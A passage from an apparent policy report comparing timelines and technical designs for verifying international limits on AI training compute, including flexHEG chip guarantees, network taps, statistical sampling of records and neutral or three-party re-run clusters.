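Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any hobbyist would spend. Such a cluster would take about a week to reach the lower training threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

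The treaty's technical body can choose from methods that include inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, re-running declared work and, eventually, mechanisms on the chips themselves to check what the declared chips are doing. If none of these gives enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off, which is much easier to check. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart pointed out that inspectors could see at a glance that chips were not running if they were stacked on a table instead of in server racks.

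The shutdown rule lets the treaty take effect before good verification technology exists, but waiting for that technology hurts the people who own and use the chips. If a reliable way of telling permitted inference from banned training took five years to develop, some chips might sit idle for all five. Governments would probably find that hard to accept when so many businesses depend on AI.

The 120-day deadline also looks tight. Scher and colleagues think authorities could find the largest data centres in days or weeks, and that intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100, yet their treaty covers anything above 16. Koopmanschap and Barten are less confident and could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 or more. Moving the chips may take longer than finding them, because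 the declared facilities might first need more space. A state could perhaps meet the deadline for the chips it was willing to declare, but the other side would need longer to be confident that it had declared them all.

Hardware might later replace some of the inspections. Scher and colleagues take from the CNAS report a development time of two to five years for hardware that protects against a covert adversary. That range differs from both the CNAS summary and the newsletter's reading. Nearly two years after the report, they knew of no significant progress, so they assume the full two to five years still lie ahead. Installation could then take another four years if new chips have to replace old ones, or one to two years if engineers can retrofit chips that inspectors have already located.

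| Route | Development | Installation | Total | Ready if work began in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrofit existing chips | 2–5 years | 1–2 years | 3–7 years | late 2028 to late 2032 |
| Replace them with new chips | 2–5 years | 4 years | 6–9 years | late 2031 to late 2034 |

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart allowed two to five years for new, more secure chips, including the time to install enough of them. The estimate for that route rose by four years in twelve months, with Scher as an author both times. It rose because the later estimate counts installation separately and uses the longer CNAS figure for it, not because any project had failed. If replacing the chips takes four years, the two-year low end of the 2024 range was never possible for any mechanism that needs a new chip.

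### The ranges that have already run out

Scher and Thiergart published their estimates in November 2024. Counted from then, the estimated time for a chip register ran out in November 2025 and the time for network speed limits in November 2026. As of December 2026, states had agreed to neither. The shortest estimates for firmware licences, trusted execution environments and tamper-evident chips had also passed, but the longest end between late 2027 and late 2029.

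As with the CNAS forecast, this neither refutes nor supports the estimates, because they are conditional on an emergency effort that governments have not made.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to a test of the estimate for location checks. Scher and Thiergart estimated that these would take two to four years. About two years later, without an emergency effort, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers. That suggests they were right that the basic method is easy, but they had allowed the extra time mainly for protecting the signing key against a state.

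A government that started now would also face a bigger job. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought there were probably a few million high-performance AI chips in the world, and that making enough sensors to monitor them could take many months or a couple of years. Epoch AI's more recent count is 20.2 million frontier chips. The two figures may not cover exactly the same chips, but the number needing sensors has clearly grown. Better algorithms also cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. Training that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024, so inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters.

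More money would help with some of this, but certain steps have to happen in order. Engineers have to design a chip before they can test it, and a rival state's own experts have to examine it before that state can trust it. Scher and Thiergart therefore want work on flexHEGs, mutually trusted clusters and chip tracking to begin before any agreement is in sight. They worry that governments will wait for a catastrophe and then need the robust versions immediately.

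## The flexHEG estimates of 2025: faster by retrofit, four to eight years inside new chips

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, published by James Petrie and Onni Aarne in April 2025, gives two estimates for a device called a flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee). If chipmakers built it into new AI chips, chips without it would stop mattering for frontier development in an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years. If engineers could add it to existing machines, deployment might come within two to four years. The report is the second of three on the idea that ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned. Aarne also co-wrote the CNAS report of January 2024, so the forecasts in the two reports are not entirely independent.

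CNAS and MIRI listed location checks, licences and operation counting as separate mechanisms. A flexHEG could do all of these, and states could change its rules later without replacing the hardware. The AI researcher David Dalrymple came up with the original concept. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect its most distinctive advantages to be in international governance, where rivals may have no inspector they both trust with their secrets.

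### How a flexHEG would work

The AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a much smaller chip, the guarantee processor, which would check the AI chip's work and sign statements about it. A statement could be as general as "this model took less than 10²⁶ operations to train", so the other side would learn whether the owner had followed the rule without seeing the model or the code.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes making the guarantee processor's design public so that every government can examine it. This is realistic for a small, simple processor, whereas Nvidia is unlikely to publish the design of a whole AI chip. Inspectors could then scan a random sample of finished processors and compare them with the published design. A state that still feared a backdoor could ask for three guarantee processors, each from a different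 manufacturer, that would run the same instructions and decide by majority vote. *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025) cites HACMS, an American defence research project that ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that programmers can write software without exploitable bugs.

The guarantee processor also needs information that the owner can't fake. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour an "interlock", a component on the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip. The guarantee processor could read what passes through and check a random sample of the AI chip's results by recomputing them. The interlock could also encrypt everything that leaves the enclosure so that only approved chips can read it, which would let a treaty limit how many chips work together. Petrie and Aarne calculate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to neighbouring chips would take roughly 3% of its computing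 power.

Counting the operations in a training run is hard because each of the thousands of chips does only a small part. In the design Petrie and Aarne sketch, every interlock keeps a list of the chips that contributed to the data it holds and the number of operations each has done. It sends this list with any data it passes on, and the receiving interlock merges the two lists, keeping the higher number for each chip. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends it back. The list then shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, a total of 3,000. A single running total would count A's work twice and reach 5,000. For a cluster of a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the data the chips already exchange.

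An owner could try to evade the count by saving a half-trained model, taking it out of the system and bringing it back as new training data. To prevent this, the system could refuse large amounts of outside data until an auditor had vouched for it or three months had passed. If each run were limited to 10²⁶ operations, a developer who wanted 10²⁷ would need ten runs in a row and would have to wait more than two years in total between them.

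States could change these rules by sending an update, which the guarantee processor would accept only if enough of the agreed parties had signed it, for example three out of five. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring a new update about every three months, after which an outdated chip would stop working. States could then shut down a rival's chips by refusing to sign, as with operating licences. One remedy is a minimum set of rules that nobody can revoke, under which the chip keeps running at reduced speed. Petrie and Aarne see it as a major drawback that the other parties couldn't fix a security flaw in the minimum rules without the owner's cooperation.

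The enclosure protects all of this from physical attack. Its walls might contain a fine wire mesh whose electrical properties change when someone drills through it. A battery would keep the sensors working when the power is off. If the sensors detected a break-in, the system would erase its signing keys and could also destroy the AI chip, for example by discharging capacitors into it. Petrie and colleagues would keep the sensors separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger the destruction remotely. Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure would be enough against a covert adversary.

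Manufacturers have used tamper-responsive enclosures for decades to protect small processors that store keys. As of April 2025, four such devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, had the highest rating under the American security standard FIPS 140. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it gets so hot. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the wall meant to keep probes out. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat today's best enclosures, and find it difficult to estimate what each break-in would cost.

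### Four ways to install it

Petrie and Aarne compare four routes. The faster ones depend more on the security of chips that already exist.

| Route | What changes | Speed | Main weakness against a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | A checking program runs on the computers that manage the AI chips | Near term | The owner can run other software instead |
| Firmware | Processors already inside the chips get new code | 2–4 years if integration is easy | Rival states can't easily audit a proprietary chip |
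| Retrofit | Engineers add a component and an enclosure to existing machines | 2–4 years if integration is easy | An attacker may detach the component or feed it false data |
| Integration | Chipmakers build the flexHEG into the chip or its circuit board | 3.7–7.9 years | It does nothing for chips already in use |

The software route relies on trusted execution environments. In early 2025, two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were already developing software that uses them to create a credible record of how a developer trained a model. Nvidia's trusted execution environments then worked only within a single server, which ruled out large training runs. In January 2026, Nvidia announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, which VentureBeat described as the first system to extend confidential computing to a whole rack, with encrypted connections among its 72 AI chips. This improves the software route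 considerably for owners who cooperate, but in 2025 Nvidia did not claim that its confidential computing could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

Firmware could do more than CNAS had in mind. Each Nvidia AI chip reportedly contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors for management and security, and some of them can access everything on the chip, including its memory. With Nvidia's help, engineers might turn one into a guarantee processor without changing the hardware. An attacker would have trouble altering its signals because they would never leave the chip. But a rival government would still have reason to distrust Nvidia's firmware.

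Integration offers the best security and the best access to data. It also makes it harder for a state to divert chips without the guarantee processor, since the two leave the factory as one piece. But Petrie and Aarne expect it to need a lot of help from chipmakers, who would have to share closely guarded designs.

### Where 3.7 to 7.9 years comes from

The estimate for integration is the sum of two periods. Chipmakers first have to add the flexHEG to all the leading chip designs, which Petrie and Aarne guess would take one to four years. Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules, but according to some of Petrie and Aarne's sources, a major change takes three years from design to release. Finishing in one year therefore seems to require a fairly small change, such as adding a component to the circuit board.

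The old chips then have to lose their importance. Petrie and Aarne take the length of this period from an Epoch AI analysis, which tracked how much computing power each generation of Nvidia chips contributed to the total. Each generation stopped being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one launched.

| Step | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Change all leading chip designs | 1 year | 4 years |
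| Wait for older chips to stop mattering at the frontier | 2.7 years | 3.9 years |
| Total | 3.7 years | 7.9 years |

The wait is this short because the stock of Nvidia computing power was doubling every 10 months, or growing about 2.3-fold each year. Old chips don't have to wear out at that rate, because new ones soon outnumber them. If every chip made after the launch has a flexHEG and nobody scraps the old ones, the old chips' share of total computing power halves each time the stock doubles:

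old chips' share = ½ ^ (months since launch ÷ months per doubling)

With a doubling time of 10 months, their share falls to about 11% after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years. If the doubling time rose to 20 months, reaching the same shares would take 5.4 to 7.8 years, and integration would take 6.4 to 11.8 years in total. Faster growth would shorten the wait.

The growth of early 2025 may not last. Petrie and Aarne doubt that it can continue beyond 2030, because AI would begin to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier chips, but you can't calculate the current growth rate from a single count. A treaty could also slow the growth. If states agreed to stop making AI chips, new chips would never outnumber the old ones, and inspectors would have to retrofit the old ones or take them out of service.

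Old chips can do as much computation as they ever could, even when they make up only a tenth of the world's computing power. That may be acceptable if a treaty is meant to watch the newest and most capable systems, as Baker and colleagues propose, but it is a serious problem if the treaty sets a fixed limit. Running at the speed Scher and colleagues assumed for their draft treaty, 20,000 H100s would reach that treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about 14 hours.

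The 3.7 to 7.9 years start when chipmakers begin active work. If they began in January 2027, the period would end between September 2030 and late 2034. The newsletter's estimate of four to eight years for tamper-proof chips is similar only by coincidence, because it covers development alone, while the flexHEG figure includes about three to four years of waiting for old chips to become less important. That leaves at most four years for design, and Petrie and Aarne don't separately allow for inventing an enclosure that a state can't defeat. If inventing one took longer than designing the chip, the whole estimate would shift later.

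### What has to go right for a retrofit in two to four years

The retrofit estimate comes at the end of a research plan. Petrie and Aarne describe what a large outside team could do with $10 million to $100 million, without waiting for chipmakers to lead. They divide the work into four projects and estimate each in person-years, the amount of work one person does in a year.

| Project | Main work | Person-years |
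|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Adapt existing seals, locks and cameras to data centres | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | Study existing network cards, then design an open processor | 12–44 |
| Record of the computation | Create a way to describe AI workloads and check the description | about 24 |
| Automatic rule checks | Write programs that test the record against a treaty's rules | 4 for basic checks, 10 or more for advanced ones |

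Together these projects would take between 42 and 92 person-years, or more if the advanced checks prove difficult. A team of 30 could finish in about one and a half to three years if nobody had to wait for anyone else's work. The projects depend on each other, although Petrie and Aarne think much of the work could proceed in parallel. Afterwards the team would have to combine the parts, let experts attack the result and test whether AI developers could work with it.

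After describing this plan, Petrie and Aarne say that deployment could occur within two to four years if integration is straightforward. That estimate seems to include the research, so adding a separate development period would probably count the same work twice. It is close to MIRI's estimate of two to five years for flexHEGs. It applies only to a tamper-evident enclosure and leaves open how much of the world's computing would be covered by the end of that period.

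The best place for the retrofit, in their view, is the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Much of the data in a large training run passes through this card, and data-centre operators can replace it. Amazon, for instance, was fitting its own network cards to Nvidia's racks of 72 chips. But chips in the same rack exchange data over faster links that bypass the network card. To check that work, the guarantee processor would have to read the chips' memory directly, and a sophisticated owner might be able to fake the readings. Nvidia's confidential computing also blocked outside devices from reading that memory, so Nvidia would have to change this security feature to let the guarantee processor in.

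Maintenance could be just as awkward. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, more than eight a day, and traced most of the unexpected ones to faulty hardware. Technicians can't easily repair a machine inside an enclosure that nobody is supposed to open, and a state could use repairs as cover for tampering. Engineers could put a whole rack in one enclosure and include spare chips, so the rack would keep working after a few failures. Larger enclosures are also quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip. But an attacker who opened one would have access to every chip inside.

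Data-centre operators would have to cooperate too. Large cloud companies already have their own systems for managing and encrypting network traffic, and replacing these would be costly. Petrie and Aarne expect a retrofit to require substantial help from chip designers or data-centre operators. If integration proves difficult, they say, deployment will have to wait until chipmakers include a flexHEG in new products, and the longer estimate would then apply.

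The number of chips also makes retrofitting difficult. To retrofit all 20.2 million frontier chips within two years, crews would have to equip nearly 28,000 a day, or about 380 racks of 72 chips. A treaty could begin with the largest sites, but crews can only retrofit chips whose location is known. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had identified the facilities that house 15% of these chips, though it was looking only for large sites.

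A working retrofit would also have to win the other side's trust. Petrie and colleagues imagine that the first versions would rely heavily on locks, seals and cameras, and that governments would adopt them for export controls or their own secure data centres. If states later wanted a treaty, their experts would review each design decision together and take sample components apart to compare them with the plans. An international body would then oversee a new design and the factories that made it. Petrie and colleagues give no dates for these steps. A state that takes part in the design could plant a subtle weakness, such as an enclosure vulnerable to a particular kind of laser attack.

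### Three years and $30 million for a prototype

Petrie and Aarne expected outside researchers to need between $10 million and $100 million. A later essay by Ammann and Dalrymple, *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, recommends a three-year programme with about $30 million of funding. IFP, an American think tank, published it in a series on preparing for advanced AI. Ammann and Dalrymple had both helped write the first flexHEG report, and their design has the same main parts.

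They don't expect chip companies to build the technology on their own, at least not quickly enough for the data centres now under construction, because no company has the right mix of skills and incentives. They suggest that a government could run the work like a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with several teams competing on different designs. Or a single non-profit could pursue one set of technical goals, which might be faster. Either way, they want the work done in the open so that outsiders can test and trust it.

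The programme would aim for a mature prototype at technology readiness level 5 or 6 out of 9, which Ammann and Dalrymple describe as demonstrating that it functions "in a relevant environment". They say the programme need not deliver anything ready for production. Engineers would then work more closely with industry to finish the design, reduce its energy use and plan for maintenance.

A prototype at readiness level 6 would be strong evidence that the parts work together and can survive the heat and workload of a data centre. It would be much weaker evidence of security, because a team could reach that level by running a flexHEG for months in a working data centre where nobody tried to break it. The programme's sponsors could set a harder test by defining the relevant environment to include a hostile laboratory with plenty of time, money and spare devices. Ammann and Dalrymple call for the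 highest security standards, but reaching level 6 doesn't guarantee that anyone has run such a test, and a failed test could force a redesign.

The budget looks tight for that. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year including overheads, $30 million pays for 100 person-years. The four projects that Petrie and Aarne describe would use 42 to 92 of those, leaving about $2 million to $17 million for test chips, integration and expert attacks. With only $2 million left, the programme could probably produce a demonstration but not test it against a serious imitation of a state's attack.

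If the programme began in January 2027, industry would receive the prototype in January 2030. Chipmakers that waited until then to start integration would need another 3.7 to 7.9 years, finishing between September 2033 and late 2037. They could save time by starting earlier, and the prototype should make their design work easier.

### The goal of 2027 and what happened

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. Companies planned to build enormous data centres between 2025 and 2030, and might still be using them for frontier development years later. If flexHEGs weren't ready in this period, many more chips would have to be retrofitted or replaced.

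The goal was ambitious even by their own estimates. Counting from April 2025, a retrofit would be ready between April 2027 and April 2029, and integration into new chips no earlier than the end of 2028. Only the fastest retrofit could have met the goal, and only if a large research effort had begun at once.

Earlier plans were more optimistic still. The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* predicted compelling prototypes by the end of 2025 and set a goal of readiness level 7 or above for every component, some of which were then at level 2. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) invited teams to raise components to level 6 or 7 and build prototypes within 12 months, with $1 million to $4 million to share. Ammann and Dalrymple later asked for about seven times the top of that range and three times as long to reach a slightly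 lower level. This may be partly because they wanted a complete system, while the fund would also accept single parts. Even so, people close to the project evidently came to think it would take more time and money.

An early flexHEG prototype, demonstrated in November 2024, measured an AI chip's power use in detail from the outside. Power was a sensible place to start, since it is hard to fake without physical changes and engineers can measure it on any chip. But the prototype did not control the chip's data path, which is the harder part of the design. Kimpson and colleagues have since found that power readings on their own do little to limit hidden work.

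The money came mainly from private donors. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in recommended grants, including $2.7 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Earendil was to receive the most, $1.34 million across two projects, followed by the engineering firm Amodo Design with $1.23 million. TamperSec was to receive $461,000, and most of the rest was for universities. The fund warned that some grants might not go through. Even if they all did, nine organisations would share less than half the minimum that Petrie and Aarne thought a serious effort would need. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offered another $2 million to $10 million, but for a wider range of chip mechanisms.

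By the start of 2026, the effort had apparently stalled, with no active projects under the flexHEG name. Companies could earn little from the technology while no government required it. Ansari's April 2026 rating of 2 to 3 for on-chip metering also covers the flexHEG version. He judged only published research and chose the lower rating when sources disagreed, so private work could be further along. As of December 2026, there is no public sign of a complete flexHEG in a commercial data centre, and large-scale deployment in 2027 looks out of reach.

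Work on some of the parts has continued. TamperSec is developing enclosures meant to stop an attacker from making nanometre-scale changes to an AI chip. A TamperSec job advertisement posted by jonathan h listed hardware design and prototyping among new engineers' duties, which suggests that the product was still in development. At the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025), researchers presented a way to use products anyone can buy to make an AI chip destroy itself when someone tampers with it, and described it as ready for immediate use. Detecting tampering is probably harder than destroying the chip, though, since a state would concentrate on getting past the sensors without triggering them.

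AI companies could fund more of this work because they want to stop thieves from copying their models. Petrie and colleagues expected that demand to drive much of the early development. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for AI chips that protect a model even when someone physically attacks the hardware. Chips built to meet it would need some of the same enclosures and encrypted connections as a flexHEG. Unlike a state cheating on a treaty, however, the owners of these chips would want the protection to work.

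## Monitoring from outside the chip: "a few years" from Oxford, no date from RAND

Another approach is to leave the AI chips as they are and monitor them from outside. Inspectors copy the data that passes through a data centre's cables, or measure the power its machines draw, and use the results to check what the owner says the machines did. A flexHEG on a network card is one version. Engineers could add simpler versions to existing data centres without waiting for a new AI chip, because these need only equipment that copies and records data, with guards and cameras to stop anyone from bypassing it.

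Two studies from July 2025 seem to differ on when this could work. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues thought states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues at RAND gave no overall date, but warned that a cheater could probably get round the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress on a list of open problems.

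### From the cable to the re-run

Suppose a treaty allows a data centre to answer chatbot queries with approved models, and the other side wants to check that it does nothing else. Engineers first put network taps on the cables into and out of each group of chips. A tap copies the passing data and turns each batch into a hash, a short string of characters computed from it. The same data always produces the same hash, any change to the data produces a different one, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The tap sends only the hashes to the inspectors, so the data, which may include customers' messages and trade secrets, stays in the building.

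The owner has to keep the data and a log of which job each stretch of it belonged to. If the owner later alters a record, the record will no longer match its hash.

The inspectors then pick some hashes at random, perhaps weeks later, and ask for the data behind them. The owner loads this data into a mutually trusted cluster, together with the model and settings it claims to have used. The cluster confirms that the data matches the hash, runs the job again and compares the two outputs. If the chips had been running a banned model, the approved model would give different outputs. Another program can check whether the job broke any rule. Only a short verdict leaves the cluster, so the inspectors learn whether the record was true without seeing the model.

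The re-run has to be very exact. AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, so the same query can produce slightly different output on different machines. An owner could hide messages in those differences, and honest records would sometimes fail the check. According to Cankaya's 2026 working draft from MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, the owner can avoid this by logging the type of chip, the exact model, the software, how the work was divided among the chips and how many queries they handled at once. Only the number of queries handled at once changes from moment to moment.

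Training is harder to monitor than inference because the chips exchange much more data. A self-contained group of a few hundred chips can answer queries with fairly little data crossing its boundary. For a large training run, either the boundary has to enclose the whole cluster, or the taps have to handle the fastest links in the building, probably by copying random fragments of the traffic.

### How many records to check

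If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspectors check *n* of them at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fraction p of the records is false, each check has a 1 − p chance of landing on a true record, and the cheater escapes only if every check does. Suppose the owner files a million records in a month and 1% are false. Inspectors who check 100 records have a 63% chance of catching the owner, and with 300 checks the chance is 95%. These chances would be the same for a billion records with 1% false, which is why sampling suits very large sites. If only 0.1% of the records are false, inspectors need about 3,000 checks to reach 95%.

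Under a strict treaty, the false share could be about that small. A cluster of 20,000 H100s would reach the MIRI draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in 14 hours, which is 0.16% of a year. If every record covers the same amount of computing and the owner spreads the banned run thinly over the year, inspectors need about 1,900 checks, or about five a day, for a 95% chance of finding part of it. If the owner did the whole run in a single day, five checks of that day's records would have about a 99% chance of catching it.

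The formula assumes that the checks are independent and that the re-run detects every false record checked. The first assumption fails if inspectors have to take records in blocks. In the simplest version of Cankaya's design, the hashes don't line up with individual files, so inspectors have to request a continuous stretch of traffic. Suppose they request three stretches of 100 records each, instead of 300 scattered records, and the owner's 10,000 false records also form one continuous stretch. The 300 checks are then equivalent to about three independent ones, and the chance of detection drops from 95% to 3%.

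A flaw in the re-run can do even more damage. If the re-run misses half of the false records at random, 300 checks still have a 78% chance of catching at least one. But if the owner finds a kind of false record that the re-run always accepts, the owner will file only that kind, and no number of checks will help. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need tests that recognise code and data designed to fool a re-run.

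### Checking that the hours add up

Sampling the records can't reveal a job that the owner never recorded, so the inspectors also compare the declared work with what the chips could have done in the time. A data centre with 20,000 chips has 480,000 chip-hours in a day. If the inspectors estimate from the re-runs that the declared jobs needed 400,000, the owner has to explain the other 80,000.

There may be an innocent explanation, since chips break down, wait for data and rarely run at full speed. To judge that explanation, the inspectors need to know how fast a well-run data centre could have done the same jobs. Baker and colleagues count estimating this speed as another unsolved problem. If the inspectors underestimate it, the owner can hide the spare time.

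Power meters help narrow the gap, but Kimpson and colleagues still found room for 5.9% hidden work under their tightest restrictions. That figure comes from the older A100. If it also held for 20,000 H100s, the hidden work could reach 10²⁴ operations in about ten days.

Cankaya describes another check for hidden data in the machines' memory. Inspectors fill all the memory with random data, then ask for randomly chosen pieces by a deadline. A machine that had kept a half-trained model would not have room for all the random data and would have to fetch some from elsewhere, which takes longer. Filling the working memory of a whole group of machines would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks hours. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has yet shown that such timing can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

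### The Oxford estimate and the neutral data centre

Harack and colleagues deliberately chose a hard version of the problem. They assume that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so verification has to cover small sites too. They also assume that better algorithms will quickly make each chip more useful, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may regulate even that work in detail. A scheme that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones.

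In their scheme, each data centre gets hardware that commits the owner to its records, and the re-runs take place in a neutral data centre that both sides build, inspect and guard, preferably in a third country. Each side might keep the power to wipe or destroy the machines there in case of a raid. If software couldn't settle a dispute, human assessors might look at the secret data and report only yes or no, perhaps by raising a flag that people outside can see. In extreme cases, the assessors might have to live in isolation for years afterwards, though Harack and colleagues think this would be unworkable in most situations.

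The owner's data centre could produce the commitments in two ways. Some AI chips already support confidential computing and could sign statements about the work they do. Alternatively, network equipment could hash all the traffic, as described above. Harack and colleagues suggest running both at once, so that a cheater would have to defeat two separate systems.

They think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chip in as little as several months. In their conclusion, they give longer figures for whole systems, without breaking them down into tasks:

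| What would be ready | Estimate | If work began in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Devices outside the chip | As little as several months | During 2027 |
| Verification at a few key data centres | About 1 year | Around January 2028 |
| Sturdier systems covering more computing | 1–3 years | January 2028 to January 2030 |
| A secure neutral data centre | Unknown | Unknown |

The last row matters most, because both versions of the scheme need a neutral data centre. Harack and colleagues think construction could plausibly start at once, but they are not sure that anyone can make one secure enough, or how long that would take. They believe that no civilian AI data centre can currently withstand a serious attack by a capable state, and that reaching this standard will take years of intense work. A neutral data centre would have to withstand attack by the states that built it. The estimate of one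 to three years therefore holds only if a secure neutral data centre, which has no estimated date, is ready in time.

The one-year crash programme is also weak because it relies on the security of chips that a state has in its own buildings. Harack and colleagues consider it viable because some of these advanced chips already support confidential computing, but doubt about their security also made many of the MIRI ranges so wide. The fastest version of the Oxford plan therefore does not really avoid the problem of untrustworthy chips. The network version would, but Harack and colleagues call it speculative because nobody has built it.

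The scheme is also harder to apply to AI systems that use outside tools such as the internet. The mutually trusted cluster can repeat a calculation but not a visit to a website that has since changed, and the owner could use such visits to move data in or out. This gap has probably become more important since 2025, as AI agents have done more of their work through such tools.

Harack and colleagues also make all their estimates conditional on political will. In one chart, they rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. In *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification*, an October 2025 post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the team wrote that a scalable system "may take a few years of intense effort" and called themselves cautious optimists.

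### Six layers and a list of open problems

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts in fields from chip security to international relations. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check a whole agreement on its own, so a cheater would have to get past all six.

| Layer | Evidence it uses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Signed records from the AI chips | The other side may not trust the supplier |
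| Network taps | Data copied from the cables | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Sensors | Power use and similar measurements, plus re-runs | Inspectors can't yet predict what honest work should look like |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | It depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistent or false answers | Accomplices may lie successfully |
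| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

The last three need little or no new technology and could provide some assurance soon. Baker and colleagues expect that, for now, cheaters could get around the first three.

The layers are only "largely independent". If taps and sensors each had a 50% chance of exposing a cheater and were fully independent, their combined chance would be 75%. But both may depend on the same mutually trusted cluster to analyse their data, and a state that secretly controlled the cluster could defeat both at once.

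Baker and colleagues also limit themselves to large violations, which they define as those using as much computing as thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. They warn that smaller ones could fall within the sensors' margin of error. The 10²⁴-operation run in the earlier example would take about a tenth of the computing that 2,000 H100s can do in two months. A system that met the RAND standard could therefore miss a run that the MIRI draft treaty bans.

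For network taps, researchers still have to find or design suitable devices, build trusted clusters, and work out how to prove from the copied traffic that the chips did only the declared job. For sensors, they need the devices themselves, better models of how much power and time each job should take, and tamper-proof enclosures. For the chip layer, they need open designs for the security features, a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design, and chipmakers willing to use the designs.

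Separate teams could design the tap, write the analysis software and build the first trusted cluster at the same time. The later steps have to happen in order. Outside experts can't attack the complete system until the teams have assembled it, and it would be risky to manufacture thousands of taps before seeing the results. Inspectors also need a working installation before they can learn which faults are normal.

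In an invented example, the slowest of the parallel projects takes two years, the attack takes six months and installation takes a year, so the system is ready after three and a half years. If the attack succeeds, and the teams need six months to repair the design and another six to retest it, the total rises to four and a half years. More money could shorten the first two years by paying for more teams, but nobody would know in advance how many times the experts will break the system. This may be a good reason to publish a list of problems without a date.

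### Each side brings its own computers

Cankaya thinks it is a mistake to look for a chip that both sides can trust. His draft describes a way to do without one, and he published it partly so that experts could point out its errors.

Cankaya's main argument is that nobody can prove a complicated chip has no backdoor. Researchers have made a backdoor by changing only the distribution of chemical impurities in the silicon, which leaves the circuit layout unchanged and is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control experts have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and by his account they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

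In his design, each side trusts only its own computers, and the parts that both sides must trust contain no digital electronics. The most important is a fibre splitter, made of fused strands of glass that split one beam of light into two identical ones. Inspectors from both sides can examine it under a microscope.

Splitters let each side check what the other's equipment sends. The inspectors' tap produces a hash of the traffic and sends it as pulses of light, and a splitter gives the owner a copy. The owner calculates the same hash from its own record of the traffic and checks that the two match. The tap could still hide secrets in the exact timing or colour of the light, so the owner's equipment converts the signal to electricity and resends it with a new laser at a time it chooses. A second splitter gives the inspectors' device a copy of the new signal, and the device confirms that the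 owner hasn't changed the hash.

Cankaya replaces the mutually trusted cluster in a similar way. Three small clusters sit in a guarded room in the owner's building, one supplied by each side and one by a third party. All three receive the same data, re-run the same job and compare verdicts, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree. Re-running a large model takes fast AI chips, which the two sides might not trust. A small, simple computer therefore gives the fast chip the job without revealing the answer the owner claimed, so even a rigged chip couldn't copy it.

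This would avoid the greatest uncertainty in the Oxford plan, because secret data would never have to travel to a neutral country. But it would create many rooms to guard instead of one or a few. Each room might hold only three racks, yet Cankaya thinks leaking even a few bits from it to the inspectors could matter. He hasn't decided whether every data centre should have its own room or several should share one.

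The design also depends heavily on physical security. Guards and sensors have to keep data from bypassing the taps by radio, sound or power line. Cankaya doesn't aim to block every leak, since a slow one would be of little use to someone secretly running a large model. Even so, suitable power-line filters are currently made in low volumes, and workers assemble and test them mostly by hand.

He wants deployment to take "weeks or months, not years" and the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. These requirements guide his choice of parts by ruling out anything that needs a new chip factory or an untested technology, but they don't predict when the design will be finished.

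### When a fault could be an excuse

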